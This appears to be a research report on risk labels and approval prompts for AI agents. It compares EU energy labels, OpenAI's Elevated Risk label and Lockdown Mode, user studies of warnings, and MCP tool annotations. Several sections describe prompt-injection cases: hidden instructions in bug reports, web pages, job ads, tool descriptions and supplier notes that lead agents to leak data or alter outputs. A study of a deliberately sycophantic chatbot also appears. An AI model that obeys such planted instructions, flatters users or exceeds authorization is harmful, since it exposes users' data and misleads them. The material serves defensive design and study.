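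Labels can also change the products on sale. If a manufacturer cuts the salt in a pizza to move from a C to a B, everyone who buys it benefits, including people who never look at the label. A small effect on shoppers could be enough to prompt this change if the manufacturer fears losing sales to a rival with a better grade.

The French trial could not measure whether labels led manufacturers to change their recipes. Ten weeks is a short time to change a recipe, and the comparison would not have shown the change because any new recipe would also have reached the stores without labels. Dubois and colleagues note that manufacturers have reformulated products in response to other labeling schemes, citing a 2010 study by Vyth and colleagues. For energy labels, *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) cites sales research that found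 that producers responded as well as buyers.

App developers responded less visibly, since few changed their privacy labels. Developers of agent tools could usefully split a connector in two, so that users who only need to search email can install a version that can't send anything. They will have a reason to do this only if the search-only version gets a visibly better grade.

### How the energy scale filled up

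Refrigerators in the European Union have carried an energy grade since 1995, originally from A (most efficient) to G (least efficient). Because each grade had a fixed threshold, more models qualified for the top grades as manufacturers improved their products.

A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose a refrigerator earns an A if it uses less than 50% as much energy as a reference model. One manufacturer's refrigerator uses 60% and another's uses 80%, and both manufacturers cut consumption by 3% a year. The first refrigerator earns an A after six years and the second after sixteen. Both then have an A, even though the second still uses a third more energy. The difference matters as much to buyers as before, but the label no longer shows it.

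Minimum standards also narrowed the scale from the bottom by removing the least efficient appliances from the market. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2010), in *Disimproving the European Energy Label's value for consumers?*, argued that the scale had not kept up with technical progress. The European Union could either tighten the thresholds or add grades above A. According to Trellis' *How to design eco-labels to influence consumers*, industry associations argued that tightening would confuse people, while consumer and environmental groups opposed adding plus signs. *Revising EU energy label* describes the 2010 outcome as a last-minute decision to add A+, A++ and A+++. Refrigerators had already used A+ and A++ since 2003.

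Heinzle and Wüstenhagen tested the plus signs in a choice experiment before the new label took effect. ZEW's *New European Union Energy Label Slows Down Sales of Energy-Saving Appliances*, a summary from a German economic research institute, reports that the data covered 2,244 choices between television sets that differed in price, brand, technology and energy use. One group saw grades from A to G, and the other saw A+++ to D. The first group would pay 133 euros more for an A than for a B, but the second would pay only 49 euros more for an A+++ than for an A++. The label's weight in decisions was also more than ten percentage points lower in the second group.

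The purchases were hypothetical, so the amounts in euros are probably too high. The difference between the groups is more credible, because both were spending imaginary money. People seem to have read A++ as already excellent and seen little reason to pay more for A+++.

The original scale may not have influenced real purchases much either. *How effective is the European Union energy label?* describes a randomized experiment with real stakes in which the label did not increase demand for efficient products.

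By the time of the reset, so many models were rated near the top of the scale that buyers could learn little from the label. In Böning and colleagues' sample of refrigerators, every model with an old label was rated A+, A++ or A+++, and 53% were rated A++. This is label inflation at the favorable end of a scale, but it can also occur at the unfavorable end, as when a marketplace scanner puts warnings on too many skills.

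A risk scale can be accurate even if it labels most tools "low risk". If developers have made most tools safe, tightening the thresholds just to spread out the grades would make safe tools look dangerous. Grade inflation is a problem when tools with the same grade still differ in ways that matter to users. To find out whether most tools are safe or the grades are inflated, a platform would have to check how often tools in each tier cause harm, not just count labels.

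### The reset of 2021

On March 1, 2021, the European Union returned to a scale from A to G for refrigerators and several other appliances. It set the new thresholds high enough to leave the A class empty at first, so that manufacturers had room to improve. A refrigerator rated A+++ could drop to anywhere from B to F without any change to the machine. The new grades separated models better than the old ones had, but in the sample that Böning and colleagues studied, 46% of models landed in F and 34% in E.

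Shops had about three weeks to replace the labels, although some discontinued models could keep their old ones until November. A customer might therefore have compared a product rated A++ on the old scale with an equally efficient one rated E on the new scale. *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label*, a choice experiment with more than 1,000 German households, tested the new scale alone and next to the old one. Böning and colleagues cite it as evidence that the new grades are easier to tell apart and that showing both labels at once may weaken the effect.

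Böning and colleagues tracked online refrigerator purchases at nine retailers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. They compared the six months before the change with six months after it, excluding a 12-week transition. The share of purchases going to F and G models fell by about 10 percentage points. Those purchases must have moved to better grades, but the estimated gains for those grades were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

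The results are preliminary, and the study had no comparison group that kept the old label. Pandemic lockdowns may have changed who was buying refrigerators online. Stricter minimum standards took effect the same day as the labels, although the researchers limited this problem by counting only models on sale both before and after.

*How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) covers most refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland. It finds that, adjusted for size and other features, the average energy use of refrigerators sold fell by between 3.3% and 4.2% from March 2021 to the end of 2022. It does not attribute this decline to the labels, since technology was improving anyway.

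To isolate the effect of the new energy labels, researchers modeled how buyers trade off price, features and electricity costs. They then simulated refrigerator purchases in February 2021, the last month of the old scale, as if the products had already carried the new grades. In the simulation, average energy use fell by 0.7% in France and 2.2% in Germany, with Belgium and Poland in between. The range of products was held fixed, so these figures leave out any improvements that manufacturers made to earn better grades.

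The same model also allows a comparison between the labels and stronger policies. In the model, taxing inefficient refrigerators and subsidizing efficient ones, by enough to correct for buyers' neglect of electricity costs, reduced energy use by 1.8% to 4.7%. Banning classes F and G reduced it by 9.6% to 15.5%, but raised prices by 6.4% to 9.4%. The ban was drastic, since those two classes included about half of the refrigerator models in the online sample just after the reset. A platform that blocked the riskiest half of its tools would probably also prevent more harm than one that labeled them, but it would remove many tools that people use safely.

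## OpenAI's Elevated Risk label

OpenAI's Elevated Risk label has only one grade, unlike the European energy label, which has seven, so a feature either carries it or doesn't. OpenAI introduced the label on February 13, 2026 in three products: ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. These products already gave users some guidance about risky features, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents the label as a way to make that guidance consistent across a short list of existing features.

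The label consists of the words "Elevated Risk" and an icon of a shield with an exclamation mark. According to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*, the label typically comes with an explanation of the risk, often through a "Learn more" link. OpenAI puts the label on its own features, mostly settings that give an agent wider access, and not on individual connectors from outside developers.

### The Codex internet access screen

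OpenAI's main example is the screen where a developer decides whether Codex can go online. In the cloud version of Codex, each task runs in a sealed-off environment on OpenAI's servers. The scripts that prepare this environment can use the internet, but by default the agent can't. A developer who wants Codex to look up documentation has to turn on internet access.

The screen shows the switch, a warning about elevated security risks, and settings that limit the access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the dangers, including prompt injection, theft of code or passwords, and malware. In its example of an attack, a developer asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report contains a malicious command disguised as a step for reproducing the bug. When Codex runs it, the command sends the message attached to the latest code change to the attacker's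 server.

The developer can reduce this risk on the same screen. One setting limits Codex to websites the developer chooses or to a preset list of about 70 common sources of software. Another blocks the types of web request that normally upload data. Either setting would have stopped the attack in the example, which uploaded data to a site outside the preset list.

The label is well placed because developers see it when they are about to take the risk, next to the controls that reduce it. Cranor's advice that warnings should include specific instructions also supports this placement. But developers turn on the same labeled setting whether they allow access to the whole internet or to a single documentation site, so they can't tell from the label how much safer the second choice is.

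### Who decides, and on what criterion

A feature qualifies for the label if using it introduces risks that safeguards across the industry do not yet fully address. OpenAI says the most common such risk is prompt injection. The criterion is based on the state of defenses rather than the amount of harm, so two features could carry the same label even if attacks succeed once in ten attempts on one and once in a million on the other.

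OpenAI alone decides which features meet the criterion, even though it also wants people to use them. It has just as much discretion over removing the label. In the February announcement, the company wrote that it "will" remove the label once it determines that security advances have sufficiently reduced the risks for general use. On the help page, it writes that it "may" do so once the risks are "reasonably mitigated". OpenAI doesn't define either standard by a test, a rate of successful attacks or an outside review, so if it removed a label, users would have to take its word that the feature had become safer.

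### Which features carry the label

The help page doesn't list the labeled features, so readers have to search OpenAI's documentation for them. In June 2026, the label appeared on at least five features in that documentation. *Agent approvals & security* showed it on network access and full access in Codex, and *Codex Chrome extension* showed it on two browser settings. It also appeared at the top of *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

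| Labeled feature | What it allows | When the agent still asks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex network access | Commands that Codex runs can reach the internet | Depends on the user's approval settings |
| Codex full access | Codex runs commands without a sandbox | Never |
| "Always allow browser content" | Codex uses websites in the user's signed-in Chrome browser | Before reading browser history, but not before using a website |
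| Browser history | Codex reads browsing history, which can include activity on the user's other devices | Every time |
| ChatGPT developer mode | ChatGPT uses all the tools of MCP servers that the user adds, including tools that change data | By default, before actions that change something |

These features leave users with very different amounts of control. Codex must ask each time it wants to see the browser history, and users can't turn that request off. With full access, it never asks for permission. OpenAI marks full access as "not recommended", and the command that turns it on contains the word "dangerously", which is a clearer warning than the label beside it.

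Full access also fits the stated criterion poorly, because it switches off Codex's existing sandbox and approval requests. So does "Always allow browser content", which removes a confirmation. In practice, the label covers both features that existing safeguards can't fully protect and settings that remove safeguards.

The list of labeled features has grown since February. The Chrome extension is newer than the label, and its documentation carried the label by May. That month, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex for Chrome*, endorsed the label on the "Always allow browser content" setting and called the setting almost certainly the wrong choice for businesses.

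OpenAI does not appear to have removed the label from any feature on the grounds that it had become safer. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that Atlas, one of the three launch products, would close on August 9 and that its agent's browsing would move to the ChatGPT desktop app. In that app's built-in browser, ChatGPT asks before using a new website unless the user has already allowed the site or chosen a looser setting, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

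### Informed choice or a shift of responsibility

OpenAI states on the help page, but not in the February announcement, that it offers labeled features on an "optional and early access basis", outside the standard representations and warranties for its generally available services. It says users should turn these features on only if they understand and are comfortable with the additional risks.

Representations and warranties are statements and promises in a contract, for example that a service will work as its documentation describes. A customer may have a claim if one of them turns out to be false. A company that loses code through a labeled feature could therefore have a weaker claim against OpenAI than if it had lost the code through an unlabeled one. How much weaker would depend on the company's contract and local law. The note does not make users liable for whatever happens.

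The phrase "early access" also blurs the difference between risk and readiness. A finished, reliable feature can still be open to prompt injection. Codex has separate labels for readiness, which run from "Under development" to "Stable". OpenAI's *Codex Manual* tells users to use "Experimental" features at their own risk because they are unstable and may change.

OpenAI presents the label as a way to help people make informed choices. It argues that some users may be comfortable with the risks and that users should be able to decide for themselves, especially when they are working with private data. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a safety document for one of OpenAI's coding models, adds that some uses of Codex are impossible unless users can turn on internet access. There is a good case for leaving the decision to users, because OpenAI can't know how much each of them has to lose. A developer whose code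 is already public has little for an attacker to steal, but turning on internet access at a bank could expose its passwords.

The label can also be read as moving responsibility from the company to the user. Critics raised this concern about the agent in Atlas, not about the label itself. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the main defense against prompt injection seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, welcomed the requirement that users opt in to the agent, but warned that this put "more responsibility in the hands of the user", who usually doesn't know the risks.

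Both readings are probably right, but the label can shift responsibility to users even if it fails to inform them. It helps users choose only if they notice and understand it, while the note on warranties applies to every labeled feature even if they haven't read it. Many won't have read it, because it is on a separate help page. Most participants in Liu and Malkin's mock store didn't even open the permissions sections on the app pages. Even users who read everything would learn what could go wrong but not how likely it is.

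The note also changes OpenAI's incentives. The company has a reason to leave the label off a feature it wants people to use, just as an app developer would rather not disclose tracking. But because the label now limits what OpenAI promises, the company also has a reason to apply it generously and remove it slowly. That could eventually lead OpenAI to overuse the label, although the handful of labels in the June documentation doesn't suggest it has.

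### Lockdown Mode

For its own staff, OpenAI sets technical boundaries around Codex, records what the agent does, and makes riskier actions explicit. It offers ChatGPT customers a similar safeguard, an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which disables or limits features instead of describing their risks. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on the same day as the label.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting targets the last step of data theft, sending the data to the attacker. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions telling ChatGPT to find a password in the conversation and open a web address with the password at the end. Normally, opening the address would deliver the password to the attacker's server. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so the request never leaves OpenAI's network.

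The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, in which ChatGPT carries out long research tasks, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. Hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the setting prevents all data leaks. Security researchers found a way past Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI has since patched the flaw, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* (2026).

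Lockdown Mode protects people only if someone turns it on. In February, OpenAI offered it only on plans for large organizations, schools and healthcare providers, and said it suited a small group, such as executives and security teams. On June 4, it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to small-business accounts that customers set up themselves. These users can also turn it off for a single chat, so someone who needs a live web page can easily drop the protection just when an attack is possible.

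Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, even though that access is OpenAI's main example of an Elevated Risk feature. A cautious Codex user therefore has to leave network access off.

In workspaces that an organization manages, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow in Lockdown Mode, which does not automatically disable every connected app. OpenAI advises them against high-risk actions, which include any use of an untrusted app, as well as changes made through a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result. It advises caution with medium-risk actions, which include reading from a trusted app and making changes that only trusted people can see.

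Under these rules, adding an event to a private calendar would be medium risk, while posting a comment on a public website would be high risk because the comment could carry stolen data to the attacker. Reading carries less risk of leaking data than writing does, but it can give an attacker something to steal. An administrator can apply this reasoning to an app that OpenAI has never examined, which isn't possible with the Elevated Risk label. The grades are only advice, whereas an optional reviewer agent in Codex denies any request it rates as a critical risk.

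### Measuring whether the label works

OpenAI does not seem to have published any figures on whether the label changed what people do. Its announcement, help pages and developer documentation contain none. The label may have sharply reduced the use of risky features or had no effect.

OpenAI could start by publishing how many people who reach a labeled setting turn it on, how many open the "Learn more" link, and how many later turn the setting off. Since Codex itself changed during the year, an experiment would be better than a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI could show the label to a random half of the developers who open the internet access screen for the first time and the guidance it used before February to the other half, so everyone would still get a warning.

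Such an experiment should also record how much internet access people allow, because counting only how many turn it on could miss most of the label's benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 5,000 developers. Without the label, 3,000 turn on access, and 1,500 of them allow every website. With the label, 2,700 turn on access, and 810 of them allow every website. The label then reduces the number who turn on access by 10% and the number who allow every website by 46%.

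Organizations that use Codex could collect some evidence themselves. According to OpenAI, they can set Codex to send activity logs to their own systems. The logs record the sandbox and approval settings at the start of each conversation, and whether a user or a preset rule approved or denied each tool call. A company could therefore count how often its staff use full access despite the label, but it could not tell from the logs how many people saw the label and decided against full access.

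None of these figures would show whether OpenAI has labeled the right features. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how often prompt injection succeeds with each labeled feature turned on, and the same rate for comparable unlabeled features. It could then state how low the rate must fall before it removes a label.

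## Warnings and approval requests inside AI agents

OpenAI has published no figures on whether its label works. Other researchers, however, have tested warnings on people using AI systems and measured what people do when an agent stops to ask for approval.

### A simulated workplace with hidden attacks

For *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, in which every task contained a hidden attack on an AI agent. Each of the 303 people they recruited online used an agent to do three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. In the cover letter task, a job advertisement contained an instruction in invisible text for the agent to spell "University" as "Universität". In the travel task, the description of a ride-booking tool contained an instruction for the agent to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

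Each participant saw one of three warnings. A static notice appeared once, at the start. A persistent reminder, with an icon and a short warning, appeared with every response from the agent. An interrupting alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

Li and colleagues counted someone as perceiving a risk if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether anything had seemed unusual. The rate was 8.6% with the static notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer participants identified the attack, which required them to describe correctly how it worked. Only 2.7% did so with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert. A traveler who senses that something is odd, but doesn't realize that the agent inflated a fare, may not know to check the price elsewhere and may still book the wrong ride.

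These rates probably count tasks rather than people, since 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack at some point. Either way, participants did not notice most attacks, even when an alert interrupted their work.

An unexplained discrepancy in group sizes weakens the comparison between the warnings. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned people to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If people ended up in a group for any reason other than chance, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The study also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the static notice had any effect. The notice may have had little effect, since only 24% of the people who received it remembered seeing it.

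Besides interrupting people, the alert gave them a clue that something was wrong, because it appeared only when the output was suspicious. The notice and the reminder appeared whether or not there was a problem. A real detector would sometimes raise false alarms, and people would probably start to dismiss its alerts.

The alert worked much better on some tasks than on others. In the cover letter task, 40% of people with the alert perceived a risk, compared with 6.3% of those with the static notice. In a web search task, the figures were 50% and 9.8%. The gap was smaller in the travel task (15% and 7.9%) and the email task (15% and 9.3%). Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A user can easily spot a strange spelling in a letter, but has to look up the real fare to discover an inflated one. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results,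 and only about 20 people did each task with the alert.

They also report that technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants, 6.8% against 9.6% with the static notice, but the gap is a handful of cases. The researchers gave one set of tasks, on coding and medical forms, to people with relevant backgrounds, so the professionals may have faced attacks that were harder to spot.

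### When a warning increases trust

Some HAT-Lab participants trusted the agent more because it came with warnings. Among people who missed the attacks, those with the reminder or the alert tended to report larger gains in trust than those with the static notice. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These users seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them.

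Risk labels in a tool directory could have the same side effect. If a few tools carry a red badge, users may conclude that the platform has checked all the others and found them safe.

Part of the increase in trust may have come from finishing three tasks without visible trouble. Still, the result is a reason not to judge warnings by how much people like them. When Li and colleagues asked which protections people wanted, 61.1% chose real-time warnings. Only 31.7% chose keeping data and permissions separate between apps, which protects users even when they aren't paying attention.

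### Labels that change opinions of an AI system

A warning can also make people more skeptical of an AI system without making them less open to its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chatbot they had instructed to be sycophantic, that is, to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with the chatbot, which treated whatever they had done as reasonable.

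A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat for the whole conversation. The mildest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Trust in its morals fell by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and its perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 with each banner. Participants also said they were a little less likely to use it again.

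The advice kept most of its influence. With the two stronger banners, people's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Their willingness to apologize or make amends barely changed.

The labels may still have influenced judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were right. The estimated falls are also not much smaller than the fall in perceived objectivity. The experiment does rule out a large effect, even though the label was on screen throughout and described exactly what the chatbot was doing.

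Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters its users in general but doubt that it is flattering them. Flattery may also work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the labels didn't change how much they felt this. That second explanation wouldn't apply to an agent that steals a password, because the theft doesn't depend on the user's feelings.

Participants also had to keep talking to the labeled chatbot, whereas someone browsing a tool directory can pick a different tool. The small drop in willingness to use the chatbot again is the more relevant result for that choice, although it reflects only what participants said they would do.

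Graded labels have a clearer effect on opinions. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people a hypothetical smart fridge and voice assistant with labels grading their data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose and anxiety fell as the grade improved, and people said they would pay more for a better grade. Text labels produced more trust than graphical ones, but people were willing to pay a larger premium when the labels were graphical.

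This shows that people understood the scale, which is unsurprising because the researcher had just explained it and everyone saw all three grades. Nobody had to notice the label on their own or give up a useful product because of it.

The more useful finding is that participants trusted unlabeled products about as much as products graded intermediate. They may have chosen the middle of the rating scale only because they knew nothing about the product. But if buyers do assume that an unlabeled product is average, voluntary labels would have the same weakness as in the French supermarket trial.

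### How often people approve

People approve nearly every request from an AI agent, even though approval requests should avoid many of the problems with labels because they always interrupt and concern a specific action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of approval requests. The figure was 97% in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

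A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans in which Claude Code set out its whole approach to a task, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But people often reject a plan because they prefer another method, so the difference in rejection rates between plans and other requests doesn't measure attention alone.

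A better test is whether people stop a clearly dangerous action. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

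The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them less careful. And Anthropic had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing approval requests with an automated check called auto mode. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, but in the company's earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

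By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had already switched to a mode that skips approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. As a result, a risk label that appears only on approval requests will reach fewer people.

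Software practitioners describe their habits more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true shares of skimmers and default approvers are probably higher.

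In the survey, about three-quarters of respondents said they paid more attention when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to allow read-only access, while 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. So practitioners already roughly sort requests by risk, though one interviewee asked for clearer risk levels. A label that only confirmed this sorting would tell them little. It would be more useful if it flagged something they couldn't see, such as that a search tool also uploads the user's queries.

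### Rules that postpone the decision

Letting users set rules in advance can reduce the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this with two other methods in a simulation with 113 people who didn't work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Their assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

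The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the user. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Approval method | People | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
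|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action. The gap with the model-review group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

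Yan added more people to the rules group after random assignment ended, which could have biased the comparison. However, the gap with the first group was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people who took part before these additions.

The rules blocked little because participants set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask." When the agent did ask, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action. Yan's experiment can't show why the rates differed, but setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

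Some of these approvals were reasonable. Everyone in the rules group who was asked to let the agent phone the airport and confirm a flight allowed it, and many travelers would welcome that call. Other approvals contradicted what participants had said before the simulation. In 56 cases, they had said the agent should never take a particular action but left it under an "ask" rule. They then approved 24 of those actions.

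The table also gives some reason to doubt that fewer requests will make people more careful. The model-review group received eight fewer requests than the first group but didn't block more of the unrequested actions. Eighteen requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about much longer sessions.

### Showing what an action would do

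Even an attentive user can't be expected to refuse a harmful action if the request looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request gives the user no reason to object.

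The researchers built a display that connects the earlier steps to the pending one. It quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact file and recipient, and includes a note that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open the records behind that note. The display doesn't show whether the action breaks the user's instruction.

Researchers tested four displays on 80 volunteers, with 20 volunteers per display. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions.

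| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

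Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two displays contained the same information, so comparing them isolates the effect of organizing it by consequence. The adjusted difference favored the new display by 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with effects from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. It is therefore uncertain whether stating the consequence helps beyond supplying the facts.

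The new display had no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The better displays also take time. At the median speeds in the table, 50 requests would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the consequence display. People who face dozens of requests a day would probably not spend that long, especially since attacks are much rarer in practice than in this study, where half of all requests were malicious and participants had good reason to read each one.

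The display also depends on software that traces where each file came from, so it can't show violations that the software misses. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The researchers also used it to block suspicious actions instead of explaining them to a person. In 120 runs with malicious instructions, one agent carried out 52 unauthorized actions when the system approved everything and 6 when the software could block them. Blocking interfered little with legitimate work, as the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs with it and 104 without it. If software can recognize violations this reliably, there is a good case for blocking them first and asking the user only about unclear cases.

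### What skill descriptions leave out

When users install a skill, they have to judge it largely by its own description. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) examined the descriptions of 878 cybersecurity skills for four kinds of information that would help a reader know what to expect.

Most descriptions (92.1%) included what the skill needs, such as input files or other tools. Fewer included what it produces (63.0%) or any limits on what it covers (51.4%). Only 19.0% included an example, and 2.3% contained all four kinds of information.

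Wen also examined six skills that search network records for signs of an intrusion. Only one included sample output. With the other five, a reader had to read the code to learn things like which command to run or what the results would contain. Many people who install a skill couldn't do that, and those who could might not bother.

The percentages are approximate because a program searched the text for headings and phrases, and nobody checked its results by hand. A description can contain the word "limitations" and still be misleading. Wen also didn't test whether any of the four kinds of information helps users understand a skill. Still, the findings show that a platform couldn't write good risk labels from descriptions alone, since about half of these descriptions omit the skill's limits.

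### Designing a warning that people use

Concrete information about the action is the best-supported feature in these experiments, because unsafe approvals fell each time a display added more of it. Interrupting users probably helps too, but only if it is rare. HAT-Lab's alert appeared when something was wrong, while Claude Code's requests appeared so often that most testers approved a dangerous one. The evidence for making warnings easy to check comes from differences between HAT-Lab's tasks. To test this properly, researchers would have to give people the same attack and alert, and vary only how easily they can check the result.

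An email agent designed along these lines would search the inbox without interrupting the user. Before sending a message to a new address, it would ask for approval, showing the address and warning that the attachment contains a password-reset email. The user could open the attachment with one click. A "high risk" badge on the email connector provides none of this, though a client could still use the risk grade, or a tool annotation, to decide when to interrupt.

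## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Tool annotations, the labels that developers write for clients to read, have been part of the Model Context Protocol since March 2025. Users rarely see them, so an annotation mostly affects people by changing whether an approval request appears.

### Four hints and their defaults

An annotation can contain up to four true-or-false statements about a tool, called hints in the specification. The table summarizes how the Model Context Protocol maintainers explain them.

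| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the developer omits it | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Skip the approval request |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Treat its results as untrusted |

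If a developer provides no hints, the client should cautiously assume that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The idempotent hint, which indicates whether a call is safe to repeat, is more about reliability than danger. If a connection drops during a call, the client may not know whether the call worked. Repeating the call is harmless if the tool deletes an email, but if the tool sends one, the recipient may get a second copy.

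Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, is one client that uses hints to decide when to ask the user for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces its default rule in the source code. Codex CLI asks before calling a tool unless the hints describe the tool as not destructive and as either read-only or not open-world. The example below applies this rule to a hypothetical email connector.

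| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search email | Yes | No | Yes | Runs it |
| Save a draft | No | No | No | Runs it |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes | Asks first |
| Delete an email | No | Yes | No | Asks first |
| Tool without hints | No (default) | Yes (default) | Yes (default) | Asks first |

The specification contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so sending an email counts as non-destructive because it only adds a message. The sender still can't take the email back, and an attacker could use it to steal data. Codex CLI asks the user for approval before running the sending tool only because the tool is open-world. A client that checked only the destructive hint would send the email without asking.

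The search tool runs without approval even though it may bring a stranger's hidden instructions into the conversation. The open-world hint is meant to help after the call, when a client could treat the results as untrusted and be stricter about what the agent does next. But developers may disagree about which tools are open-world. The maintainers note that "external" could mean anything beyond the user's computer or anything beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs.

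Each hint also applies to a whole tool. If one tool can both read and delete records, its developer can't accurately mark it as read-only, and the client has to ask the user to approve harmless reads too. Anthropic therefore rejects such catch-all tools from its connector directory and requires developers to split them.

### The dispute over untrusted hints

When the protocol's developers discussed adding annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, thought the information would be valuable if clients could trust it, but he wondered what a client could do with a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display name, though he was most concerned about statements about what the tool does.

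As a compromise, the specification calls the statements hints, makes distrust the default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

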